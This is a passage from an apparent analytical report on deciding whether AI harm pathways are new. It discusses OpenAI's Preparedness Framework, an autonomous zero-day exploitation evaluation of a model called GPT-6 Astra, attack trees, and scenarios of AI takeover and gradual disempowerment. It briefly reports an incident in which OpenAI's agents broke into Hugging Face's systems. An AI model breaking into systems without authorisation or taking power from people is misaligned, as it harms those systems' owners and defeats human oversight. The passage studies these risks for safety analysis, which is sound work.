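The rule works worst where defences are weakest. If David C is right, the only measure that fully stops prompt injection in some systems is not to use a language model, which he advises where the remaining risk is intolerable. Many unrelated AI harms may also have no complete remedy except leaving the system switched off. The rule would put all of these harms in one entry because they share the least burdensome measure that fully stops them, although researchers looking for better defences would need to study each separately.

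The CVE Program avoids this by assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists. A list of harm pathways could do the same. Until somebody finds a sufficient defence against a pathway, the list's editors could decide whether it needs its own entry by comparing what the attacker does and needs, as MITRE's editors do.

#### Verdicts that change

Defences also change, which can change whether a pathway counts as new. In an example from MITRE's 2005 guidance, a program lets attackers reach forbidden files by typing "../" in a file name. The next version blocks that string, but "....//" still works. The guidance gives the second string its own identifier because it affects a version that the first does not. Before the fix, both strings might have counted as ways of exploiting one flaw.

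The current CVE rules go further and allow for a product becoming vulnerable even though nobody has changed it. For example, faster computers can make an old encryption method insecure. Authorities may also merge or split identifiers, and they must give a reason when they reject a published record.

AI can have the same effect on a harm pathway. Suppose a bank recognises telephone customers by their voices, and this stops almost every impostor. When voice cloning becomes cheap, the check fails, and impersonation with a cloned voice needs its own entry. If the bank then starts calling customers back on their registered numbers, that stops both mimics and clones, and the entries can merge again.

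Both changes are correct for the bank, because its list should reflect what it has to do now. Recording the measure and the date beside each entry would help the bank see when to review it, which is when the measure fails or a cheaper one appears. The rule is much less suitable for deciding who discovered a pathway or counting how many new ones AI has created, because the cloned-voice fraud went from new to a restatement though the fraudster's method did not change.

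## New if the harm was out of reach without AI

A counterfactual test compares what people can do with AI to what they could do without it, and counts a pathway as new if its harm was out of reach without AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to decide which model capabilities need special safeguards, includes a version of this test. One of the conditions for OpenAI's closest attention is that a risk is "net new".

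The test is good at measuring what AI contributes to a harm, which a developer needs to know before deciding how tightly to restrict a model. It is much worse at identifying new pathways, because it compares only outcomes, not the routes to them. For example, a criminal with an AI model could do unprecedented damage by a method that other criminals have used for decades.

### What counts as net new

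Version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, sets five criteria for the capabilities that OpenAI tracks most closely. Under four of them, the capability must have an identifiable causal pathway to a harm, the harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must either be immediate or have no feasible means of prevention once the outcome has occurred.

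The remaining criterion is that the outcome is net new, meaning that nobody without frontier AI, the most capable kind of model, can currently bring it about "as described" with existing tools and resources. The description can include the outcome's scale, who causes it and what it costs them. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of existing tools.

Whether a harm is net new often depends on the details given about scale, attacker and cost. In an earlier example, fifty fraudsters used AI agents to make a million calls in a year and stole £40 million. Suppose each call costs 5p, or £50,000 in total. Human impersonators succeed five times as often, so they could steal the same amount with 200,000 calls, but at £5 a call they would cost £1 million. "Fraudsters steal £40 million by telephone" is not net new, because a rich gang could have hired the impersonators, but it becomes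 net new if the description adds that the fraudsters spent only £50,000.

Let *C*<sub>0</sub> be the cost of an outcome without AI and *C*<sub>1</sub> the cost with it. The outcome is net new for an attacker with budget *b* if *C*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *b* < *C*<sub>0</sub>. The same outcome can therefore be net new for a gang with £100,000 but not for one with £2 million, so a claim that a harm is net new is incomplete unless the analyst specifies the attacker.

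The inequality sets no minimum saving, so if AI made the fraud a penny cheaper, the outcome would be net new for a gang that had been a penny short. OpenAI's severity criterion excludes most such trivial cases from the framework, but an analyst who uses "net new" without the other criteria would count them as new.

Slopsquatting shows the opposite problem. It can't exist without AI, because it depends on a code-writing model making up a package name, but attackers could already get their code running on a developer's computer through typosquatting. Slopsquatting easily passes the anticipation test, but it is net new only if it reaches more developers, costs less or requires less skill than typosquatting.

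### A baseline in the past

A fixed baseline shows the cumulative increase in risk, which a developer can miss by comparing each model only with the one before it. Suppose a novice with 2021 tools has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous project, and each of five successive models multiplies that chance by 1.5. Each increase looks modest, but by the fifth model the chance is about 7.6% (1% × 1.5<sup>5</sup>).

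The disadvantage of this test is that a pathway still counts as new after it becomes widely known, because "net new" means that AI made the outcome possible, not that nobody had described it. If criminals adopted an AI-dependent fraud in 2023 and every bank now knows about it, the fraud is still net new against a 2021 baseline. A team searching for overlooked pathways could fill its list with such cases without discovering anything.

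The framework does let OpenAI change the point of comparison when it decides how strong its safeguards should be. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

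The framework calls this provision "marginal risk". A sensible argument for it is that restricting one model prevents less harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if several developers reason this way, each can claim to add little to a risk they have created together. OpenAI says the requirement to stay more protective is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use the same term in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper about models that anyone can download. They ask how much risk such a model adds beyond what existing technology allows, given existing defences. This gives an amount, whereas "net new" gives a yes or no, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

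Suppose a thousand groups can already carry out some attack, and each has a one in a thousand chance of trying it in a given year, so there is one attempt a year on average. If AI systems encouraged these groups and tripled that chance, there would be two more attempts a year, but the attacks would not be net new because every group could already have carried them out. If AI instead brought the attack within reach of ten more groups, each with the original one in a thousand chance of trying it, the outcome would be net new for those groups, although it would add an average of one attempt a century.

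### Existing vectors and new ones

OpenAI also distinguishes High capability, at which a model could significantly increase "existing risk vectors" for severe harm, from Critical capability, at which a model presents a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, describes this as a distinction between existing and unprecedented pathways.

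OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against severe harm before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development.

At first sight, this distinction conflicts with "net new". A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Removing a bottleneck can make an outcome net new, since attackers can then operate at a scale or cost that was impossible before. Yet OpenAI describes the danger as a greater volume of existing kinds of attack and classifies the result as the growth of an existing vector.

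The two ideas are compatible because "net new" describes an outcome, "vector" describes a route, and an old route can lead to an outcome that used to be out of reach. "Net new" doesn't mean "new pathway", because OpenAI says the harms at the High level mostly follow existing pathways.

The line between High and Critical is therefore more relevant than the phrase "net new" for deciding whether a pathway is new. But OpenAI doesn't explain how to tell when a vector is "qualitatively" new, and its specific thresholds don't depend on novelty alone. In each of the three categories it tracks, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. For biological and chemical threats and for cybersecurity, only one of the two requires novelty. The column headings below are this report's interpretation of the thresholds, not OpenAI's labels.

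| Category | High | Critical because of novelty | Critical because of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Completes the whole process for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | Devises and carries out novel strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention |

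The threat in the last column can be an old one. A model that produced a known, regulated biological agent by itself would still be Critical, because no human would be doing the work.

The third category, AI self-improvement, is defined partly by speed. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 rate. OpenAI draws the line there because new risks could appear faster than its staff could identify and control them. That justifies caution, but a fivefold increase in speed is a difference of degree.

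#### How other developers draw the line

Anthropic separates chemical and biological weapons into non-novel (CB-1) and novel (CB-2). This division is easier to apply than OpenAI's thresholds because it depends only on whether the weapon is already known, while OpenAI's thresholds also vary the person's expertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes the High level as a novice pursuing a known pathogen and the Critical level as an expert pursuing a novel one.

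That leaves out experts who pursue known pathogens and novices who pursue novel ones. The experts may not need AI, so the outcome would not be net new, which would explain their omission. A novice pursuing a novel pathogen would presumably be at least as alarming as an expert doing so.

OpenAI says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed its five criteria. The framework's 2025 version reserved its most serious level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and put models that gave significant help without enabling it one level below. Both levels concern the same scenario and differ only in how much the attacker depends on the model. Meta's distinction is therefore a purer counterfactual test than OpenAI's, but it is even less informative about whether the route is new.

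### Finding the bottleneck by its cost

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide a more precise way to measure AI's contribution to a cyberattack. They divide the attack into stages and estimate how much time, effort and expertise each stage takes. They then concentrate on the most demanding stages, where AI could do the most to make the whole attack easier.

The following example uses invented costs, scaled so that the attack costs 100 without AI. Model A is good at researching targets, and Model B is good at finding software flaws.

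| Stage | Without AI | With Model A | With Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research the target | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Find an unknown flaw | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Write code to exploit it | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Copy the data | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 60 |

Model A cuts the cost of research by 86% but the total cost by only 6%. Model B cuts the cost of finding a flaw by two thirds and the total cost by 40%. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit are the only bottlenecks under the one-tenth rule that Murray and colleagues report.

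This approach can set a minimum for how much difference AI must make, which "net new" doesn't specify. An analyst could call an outcome net new only if AI substantially reduces the cost of a bottleneck. The attack would then count as net new with Model B but not with Model A, even though both models let somebody carry out an attack they previously couldn't afford.

The costs depend on the attacker. An intelligence service might already have a stock of unknown flaws, while a novice might be unable to find one at any price. The analyst therefore needs a separate table for each type of attacker. Every table would list the same four stages, so even a large fall in the total cost would not show that AI had created a different route.

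OpenAI considers similar barriers in its threat models for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. For cyberattacks, it assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort needed to find flaws, write exploits, link the steps and sustain an intrusion. For biological threats, it expects novices to be held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, and experts pursuing something novel to face several hurdles, including the need for creative ideas and design.

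### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

A model needs to meet only one of the two Critical conditions for cybersecurity, and OpenAI does not specify which one Astra met. Its summary closely follows the condition about unknown flaws. According to OpenAI, Astra can find such flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and write working attacks on them, given suitable tools and access, without a person directing every stage. The main evidence also concerns finding and attacking unknown flaws. One outside test measured performance on long attacks, but the tests that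 OpenAI highlights did not assess whether Astra's strategies were novel.

#### The evidence

In OpenAI's tests, experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas or influence the direction of its research. Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took it another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in 12 hours or less.

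Irregular, a security company, tested Astra independently and got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's browser and operating system tests show that Astra can defeat some hardened systems, but it is less certain that Astra can defeat "many", as the threshold requires.

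Many of the published comparisons are also with GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, in a test of software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke through one. This shows rapid progress between models, but showing that the outcome is net new requires a comparison with people who have no frontier AI. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that an expert can take months to find an unknown flaw. Astra took 41 hours on the browser, which suggests it saves a lot of time. A better test would give human researchers the same targets and the tools of 2021.

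The biological results have a similar weakness. The threshold for the High level concerns how much a model helps a novice beyond what 2021 tools offer, but OpenAI mainly compared Astra's scores on four relevant tests with those of experts. Astra passed three of the four. It scored 63% on one of those three, below the 80% needed to pass, and passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as High in this category as a precaution and says that laboratory studies may change the conclusion.

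#### Whether Astra's threshold concerns novelty

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. Every zero-day is new to the maker when an attacker first uses it, but finding and exploiting zero-days is an old harm pathway.

Human attackers were using novel zero-days long before AI could help them. OpenAI could object that its framework counts such attacks among "novel cyber operations", which it considers especially dangerous because they are unpredictable and scarce, but the earlier human attacks also fit that category. Astra is different because it can do the work without human guidance, on a wide range of systems.

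Astra's classification is therefore good evidence that AI has relieved a serious bottleneck, but weak evidence that AI has created a new type of attack. OpenAI says it must guard against both malicious people using Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The second is a better candidate for a new pathway because it may involve no malicious person.

### The framework since August 2026

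On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The press described the plan more strongly, as in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In that breach, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's post discusses monitoring, alignment and security during training, but it does not mention "net new" or propose different definitions of High and Critical.

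OpenAI still seems to use those definitions. Its documents on Astra in September repeat both Critical cyber conditions from April 2025. In November the company also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates that model Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two categories. This makes it the first model OpenAI has released externally at the High level for self-improvement.

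OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes new procedures such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI did not appear to have published a third version of the framework by then.

OpenAI has changed its response to the Critical level more than its definition of that level. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified them. By September 2026, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and judged them sufficient for release.

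### What the filter leaves out

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complains that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable threats that meet all five of its criteria. Because a risk must meet all five, a mistake on any one of them can exclude it. If each criterion wrongly excluded one serious risk in ten, and the mistakes were independent, the five together would exclude about 41% of serious risks (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>).

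The "net new" test has a limitation too, because it depends on what people can do and not on how often they do it. The thousand groups in the earlier example could triple their attacks without producing a net new outcome. An old and terrible harm could also not count as net new if the people most likely to cause it never needed AI, as with a coup by generals who already command enough soldiers.

It is harder to show that the filter has excluded a particular risk in practice. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in version 2, it cited its definition of severe harm and the need for solutions across society, not whether the harm was net new. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a "research category" of capabilities that it studies but does not track as closely, partly because nuclear weapons are hard to study without classified information.

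OpenAI has reasonable grounds for a narrow framework. It says that a high bar helps the most severe risks get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety measures cover many lesser harms. It also points out that a net new risk may need significant safeguards in advance, because past deployments can't provide experience of a harm that has never happened. A developer can at least study previous cases of an existing harm.

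These reasons justify using "net new" to decide where a developer should prepare first, but not to delete a pathway from a general list of AI harms, because the people maintaining that list may be the only ones watching for it. They could instead record beside each entry how much easier AI makes the harm, for which attackers, and compared with which year's tools.

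## New if its causal structure is different

OpenAI's "net new" criterion is about outcomes, so a new route is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it. A causal test is about the route, meaning the steps in a pathway and how they depend on one another. Under this test, two descriptions are of the same pathway if they have the same steps and those steps depend on one another in the same way. Renaming the steps does not make the pathway new. For example, a telephone fraud follows the same route whether people call it "vishing" or "voice-based social engineering".

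Researchers have defined this idea mathematically for cyberattacks, so two people who have drawn their diagrams can check rigorously whether they match. But the mathematics doesn't determine what the diagrams should include, and people often disagree about that. This kind of disagreement is a large part of the argument over whether "gradual disempowerment", an account of how humanity might slowly lose control to AI, describes a new risk.

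### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The goal sits at the top and branches into smaller goals, down to basic actions that the analyst does not divide further. At an AND branch the attacker must achieve everything below it, and at an OR branch any one item is enough. The security specialist Bruce Schneier introduced the term, although engineers had long drawn similar "fault trees" to show how systems fail. Schneier did not formally define what a tree means, according to Mantel and Probst (2019), but other researchers later did.

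In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk (2006) proposed defining an attack as the collection of basic actions it requires, and the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it allows. Two trees are equivalent if they allow the same set of attacks, even if their internal shapes differ.

Suppose a burglar has to open a door (A) and can deal with the lock by forcing it (B) or picking it (C). One analyst draws a single route, in which the burglar does A and either B or C. Another draws two routes, one with A and B and one with A and C. Both trees allow the same two attacks, {A, B} and {A, C}, so they are equivalent:

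A and (B or C) = (A and B) or (A and C)

The second analyst's list is longer but contains no extra pathway. Mauw and Oostdijk give the example of a tree of ways to get a free lunch. It has three main branches, such as eating and then leaving without paying, but allows six attacks, so counting branches gives a different total from counting attacks.

Mauw and Oostdijk prove that two rules are enough to turn any tree into any equivalent one. One is the equation above. The other removes an intermediate goal that the attacker can reach in only one way, and puts the actions below it in its place. Two analysts can use these rules to reduce their trees to plain lists of attacks and compare the lists.

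The definition depends on labels. If one analyst writes "phone the clerk" and another writes "vishing", they have to agree that they mean the same action before comparing the structures. Without labels, stealing a key and opening a door would have the same structure as buying a stamp and posting a letter. Analysts need labels that are neither too narrow nor too broad, but attack trees don't provide a way to choose them.

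### When order matters

Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately left causal relations between actions, including their order in time, out of their definition. For example, it doesn't capture the fact that a burglar has to force the lock before opening the door. This is a serious omission for a test of causal structure.

*Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) fills the gap with another type of branch, called SAND, which requires the attacker to achieve everything below it in a fixed order. In the paper's example, an attacker wants full control of a file server and has two routes. On one, the attacker exploits the file-transfer service to upload a list of trusted computers, uses that trust to run commands remotely, and then exploits a memory flaw to gain full privileges. Each step makes the next one possible. On the other, the attacker exploits flaws in two pieces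 of login software, in either order.

Under their definition, each attack is a graph showing which actions come before which, and two trees are equivalent if they produce the same set of graphs. The pair below uses the first two steps of the server attack. The middle column treats SAND as an ordinary AND because Mauw and Oostdijk's trees have no ordered branches.

| Tree | Meaning without order | Meaning with order |
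|---|---|---|
| SAND(upload list, run commands) | {upload list, run commands} | upload list → run commands |
| SAND(run commands, upload list) | {upload list, run commands} | run commands → upload list |

The trees are equivalent unless the definition takes the order of steps into account. The reversed version would fail because the server does not yet trust the attacker's computer, so a definition that ignores order cannot distinguish an attack that works from one that doesn't.

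Jhawar and colleagues also prove that the two definitions always agree about trees with no SAND branches, so adding order to the mathematics can separate two pathways only if an analyst has specified an order. But an analyst can specify one needlessly. Putting the two login flaws under a SAND branch would produce a tree that isn't equivalent to the original, even though the attack works in either order. Patent examiners generally want a new result before they credit a reordered step, but the mathematical definition doesn't require one. Planting false account details before a fraudulent payment request would therefore count as a different route just because someone drew the steps in that order.

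Both definitions also take into account how often an action occurs, so two calls from cloned voices are not equivalent to one. A definition based on ordinary logic would treat them as equivalent, because "A and A" means the same as "A". Jhawar and colleagues note that the choice between the two approaches depends on the analyst's assumptions, such as whether the attacker can reuse a resource.

Attack trees also suit only some harms. They start from an attacker's goal and cannot contain loops, whereas some AI harms might have no attacker and grow through feedback. In those cases, an analyst can still compare what depends on what, but has no mechanical procedure for checking the answer.

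### How much detail a cause needs

Philosophers have a principle for choosing how specifically to describe a cause. In a 1992 paper on mental causation, Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. "The triangle was scarlet" is too specific an explanation because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. "The triangle was coloured" is too general because the pigeon would have ignored green. "The triangle was red" is proportional to the effect because it includes everything the peck required and nothing more.

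James Woodward later developed the idea in terms of variables and interventions. On his account, a good description of a cause identifies which changes to the cause would change the effect, and omits distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

Neither philosopher was writing about threats, so applying their principle to harm pathways is a proposal of this report, not an established method. Under this proposal, a detail should be kept only if changing it would change whether or how the harm occurs. Any change alters something about how an event occurs, so a reasonable limit is to count a change only if it affects which other steps have to happen.

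Slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a package name that an AI model has invented, shows how the rule works.

| Detail | What happens if it changes | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker registers the name at a weekend | Nothing, because any other day would do | No |
| One particular model invents the name | The attacker collects names from another model in the same way | No |
| A model's invention, not a typing error, is the source of the name | The attacker has to guess misspellings and wait for a different mistake | Yes |

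The rule therefore excludes the weekend, which the anticipation test could not, and keeps slopsquatting separate from typosquatting. It also excludes descriptions that are too general, such as "an attacker deceives a developer", because most deceptions would not lead anyone to install a malicious package.

The third row depends on the words "or how". If the rule covered only whether the harm occurs, misspelled and invented names would be like scarlet and crimson, since either can get the attacker's code onto a developer's computer, and slopsquatting would be a restatement. That version would merge every route to the same harm, which defeats the purpose of comparing routes, though someone who cares only about the result could defend it.

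The answer also depends on how the analyst describes the harm. The fraudster's choice of bank account is irrelevant if the harm is "the firm loses money", but it may be crucial if the harm is "the firm loses money that nobody can recover", because some accounts are easier to freeze. Analysts therefore have to agree on the harm before deciding which details of the route to keep.

### The dispute over gradual disempowerment

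*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI systems become better and cheaper at most work, firms that insist on human control will lose to firms that don't. Workers will lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or influence events, and may even struggle to survive.

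Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which humans lose control with only incremental progress in AI, "without any coordinated power-seeking". They say individuals and institutions "following their local incentives" can be enough to cause this. They contrast it with the usual scenarios, in which humans lose control fairly suddenly because AI capabilities jump or AI systems betray them together.

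There are two obvious earlier descriptions. The first is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Part I, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which leads to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For instance, AI systems might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. In Part II, AI systems that try to expand their own influence cause sudden breakdowns. The second is by the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2021 described several scenarios in which many AI systems take over together. In one, the "production web", automated companies trade more and more with each other and eventually use up resources that humans need.

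Published scenarios of AI takeover differ mainly in how suddenly AI capabilities grow, how many AI systems take over, and what those systems pursue.

| Variable | Classic sudden takeover | Christiano's Part I | Production web | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability | Sudden | Gradual | Gradual | Gradual |
| AI systems that take over | One | Many | Many | Many |
| What they pursue | A goal that conflicts with human interests | Measurable substitutes for what people want | Maximum production | Possibly just what each was told to do |

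Gradual disempowerment differs from the classic takeover in every row of the table. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this comparison and calls the gradual scenarios "a new class". But Christiano and Critch had already described gradual scenarios with many AI systems, so speed and the number of systems don't make the 2025 account new, and only the difference in the last row could.

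#### If AI systems did what people wanted

A difference in the last row matters only if it changes whether or how people lose control. If every AI system faithfully did what its user wanted, the catastrophe in Christiano's Part I would largely disappear, because it comes from systems that pursue the wrong measure. If gradual disempowerment would also disappear, both scenarios depend on misalignment, meaning that AI systems have goals people don't want them to have. If gradual disempowerment would continue, it has a different cause.

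Several critics think gradual disempowerment would mostly disappear as a problem if each AI system served its user. In the comments on the post *Gradual Disempowerment*, someone called Ryan doubts that the scenario is plausible if developers can cheaply build such systems. Ryan argues that shareholders, board members and officials would ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would cost them their power, and would oppose it if so, out of self-interest and without needing to coordinate. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that the problem would not survive "corrigible" AI, meaning a system that acts as an extension of its user.

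The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people who lose their wages can still own capital, and that governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. It estimates that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. That figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is fairly strong. It's hard to see why the few people who control the leading companies and states would all let themselves lose power while truthful AI advisers warned them about it.

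Elsewhere in the discussion, one of the paper's authors conceded that the paper had not directly addressed Ryan's objection. An author replied to Ryan that competition operates at many levels, so the outcome depends on how hard it is for people to coordinate. If coordination is hard, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

Another reply in that discussion is more useful for deciding whether the pathway is new. According to this reply, organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI, so AI systems may serve the organisations. A government's AI might tell a citizen that avoiding disempowerment requires massive reform of the government, then refuse to help because its overseers are loyal to the government as it stands. This AI is doing what its operator wants, so if the operator's interests have drifted from the public's, a more obedient AI makes things worse.

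That causal structure differs from Christiano's Part I, in which the systems fail to pursue what people really want. But it counts as a separate harm pathway only if it can end with everyone disempowered. If the critics are right that faithful AI would always let some people keep control, only the version with misaligned AI can end that way, and that version is much closer to Christiano's. Whether the scenario is new therefore depends partly on a forecast of how much power owners and officials would keep.

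Whether a pathway is new also depends on the harm. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* denies that gradual disempowerment is "an important *sui generis* risk" (a risk of its own kind), and compares the most distinctive version of it to Christiano's Part I. But the essay accepts that the same process could concentrate power in a small elite. It calls this an "importantly different route" from a coup, because the elite could let markets and culture take their course without trying to seize power. Under a causal test, that is a new route to a known harm, at least compared with a coup.

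#### If institutions still needed people

A different change to the scenarios shows which earlier description is closest. Suppose AI systems became just as capable, but firms and states still needed human workers to function. The table gives the likely effect of each change, inferred from how the scenarios work.

| Change | Christiano's Part I | Production web | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
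| Every AI system faithfully serves its user | Harm largely stops | Disputed | Disputed |
| Firms and states still need human workers | Harm can continue | Harm largely stops | Harm largely stops |

AI systems could pursue bad measures even in an economy full of human workers, so the second change would not remove Christiano's problem. It would remove most of the problem in the other two scenarios, because institutions that need people have a reason to keep them alive and fairly content.

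Critch's production web is therefore a closer match than Christiano's Part I. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later version of it, from a 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Stuart Russell, and say that this scenario "matches ours". In that version, competition leads companies to automate and to prefer dealing with other automated companies, until they form a closed loop with no commercial incentive to protect people. The essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* instead describes Kulveit and colleagues' work as "further grounding" for Christiano's prediction, the less similar of the two predecessors.

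Kulveit and colleagues mainly add an explanation of why the usual defences might fail. If AI takes people's jobs, a government could tax AI companies and support everyone from the proceeds. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so solving the economic problem would make the political one worse. Culture could weaken resistance too, if AI systems produced most of what people read and watched. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence both politics and culture.

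Without these connections between systems, a government that still served its citizens might protect them from an economy that didn't. The connections can change whether the harm occurs, so the rule keeps them. The critics could reply that the connections might help people, since consumers with money would still influence what AI systems produce. That is a good reason to doubt the prediction, but it doesn't make the mechanism the same as an earlier one.

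The central route in *Gradual Disempowerment* restates the production web, but the paper substantially extends it by explaining how states and culture could block an escape. Kulveit and colleagues describe their argument as a generalisation of earlier work on how AI affects such systems in isolation, which seems about right.

### Who chooses the variables

These verdicts depend on the choice of rows in the tables. If the only rows were speed and the number of AI systems, Christiano's Part I, the production web and gradual disempowerment would all count as one pathway. Adding a row for what the systems pursue would make them three. Adding a row for dependence on human workers instead would make them two, because the production web and gradual disempowerment match on that row.

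The formal version of the test has the same problem, as Mauw (2016) shows in a set of slides about robbing a deposit box. In one tree, the robber gets into the bank with a hammer or a key and uses a hammer on the box. In the other, the robber only uses a hammer. The trees are the same if we compare which tools the robber must have, because a hammer is necessary and sufficient in both, but they differ if we compare how quickly the robber can finish. Using the key takes 2 units of time and using the hammer takes 3, so the fastest attack takes 5 units in the first tree and 3 in the second.

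Horne, Mauw and Tiu (2017) point out in *Semantics for specialising attack trees based on linear logic* that the meaning of an attack tree depends on the kind of question it is used to answer. Researchers have not settled on one meaning for all purposes, and *Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining* (2024) still reports "no common agreement".

The proportionality rule limits this freedom, because an analyst can't make a pathway count as new by adding a variable that has no effect on the harm. But analysts can apply the rule only to variables that somebody has proposed. This is a particular weakness in a search for overlooked harms, since an overlooked pathway may well differ from known ones in a way nobody has thought to record.

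Adding a variable can split one pathway into two, but it can't merge two pathways that already differ in a way that matters. A finding that two pathways are the same is therefore more provisional than a finding that they are different. Anyone who calls a pathway a restatement should list the variables they compared, so that a critic can point out a missing one. In the dispute over gradual disempowerment, for example, it seemed enough to ask whether the AI was aligned until somebody asked whether it was aligned with a person or an institution.

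## The view that AI produces new versions of old harms, not new kinds

The causal test and the five rules before it each classify some AI harm pathways as new, though they differ on which ones. The seventh answer is that AI produces no new kinds of harm. On this view, AI gives people new ways to steal, deceive and injure, but those harms are ancient, so every AI harm is a new version of a familiar one.

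The argument is older than today's AI. In 1976 Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University, noticed that ethical problems often changed when computers were involved, and came to think that computers sometimes created entirely new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, his colleague Deborah Johnson agreed that computers could give old problems "a new twist" but doubted that they created problems nobody had seen before. Other philosophers joined in, and the exchange became known as the uniqueness debate.

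Johnson's side has the better case about kinds of harm, but that doesn't settle whether a pathway is new, because two pathways to the same kind of harm can call for different responses.

### Policy vacuums

The usual starting point is *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), by the philosopher James Moor. Computers let people do new things, and often no rule exists for whether or how they should do them. Moor calls this a policy vacuum. It often comes with a conceptual vacuum, in which people can't write the rule because they don't yet understand what they are dealing with.

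Moor's example is the protection of computer programs. Lawmakers first have to decide whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, a process, which patents protect, or something more like an algorithm that nobody owns. He points out that their choice also determines when two programs count as the same. People who compare harm pathways similarly have to decide what a pathway consists of before they can count any.

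Moor expected these vacuums to multiply because computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can make them do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. He therefore expected computers to spread into every institution and change what some institutions are for. In the 1984 US presidential election, for example, television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. Besides asking how well computers count votes, people now had to ask whether an election is fair if some voters know the result before they vote.

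For Moor, a basic problem in computer ethics is one in which the technology is essential and people are uncertain what to do, or even how to understand the situation. A burglar who steals office equipment that happens to include computers does not create such a problem, because everyone knows what the burglar did and which law applies.

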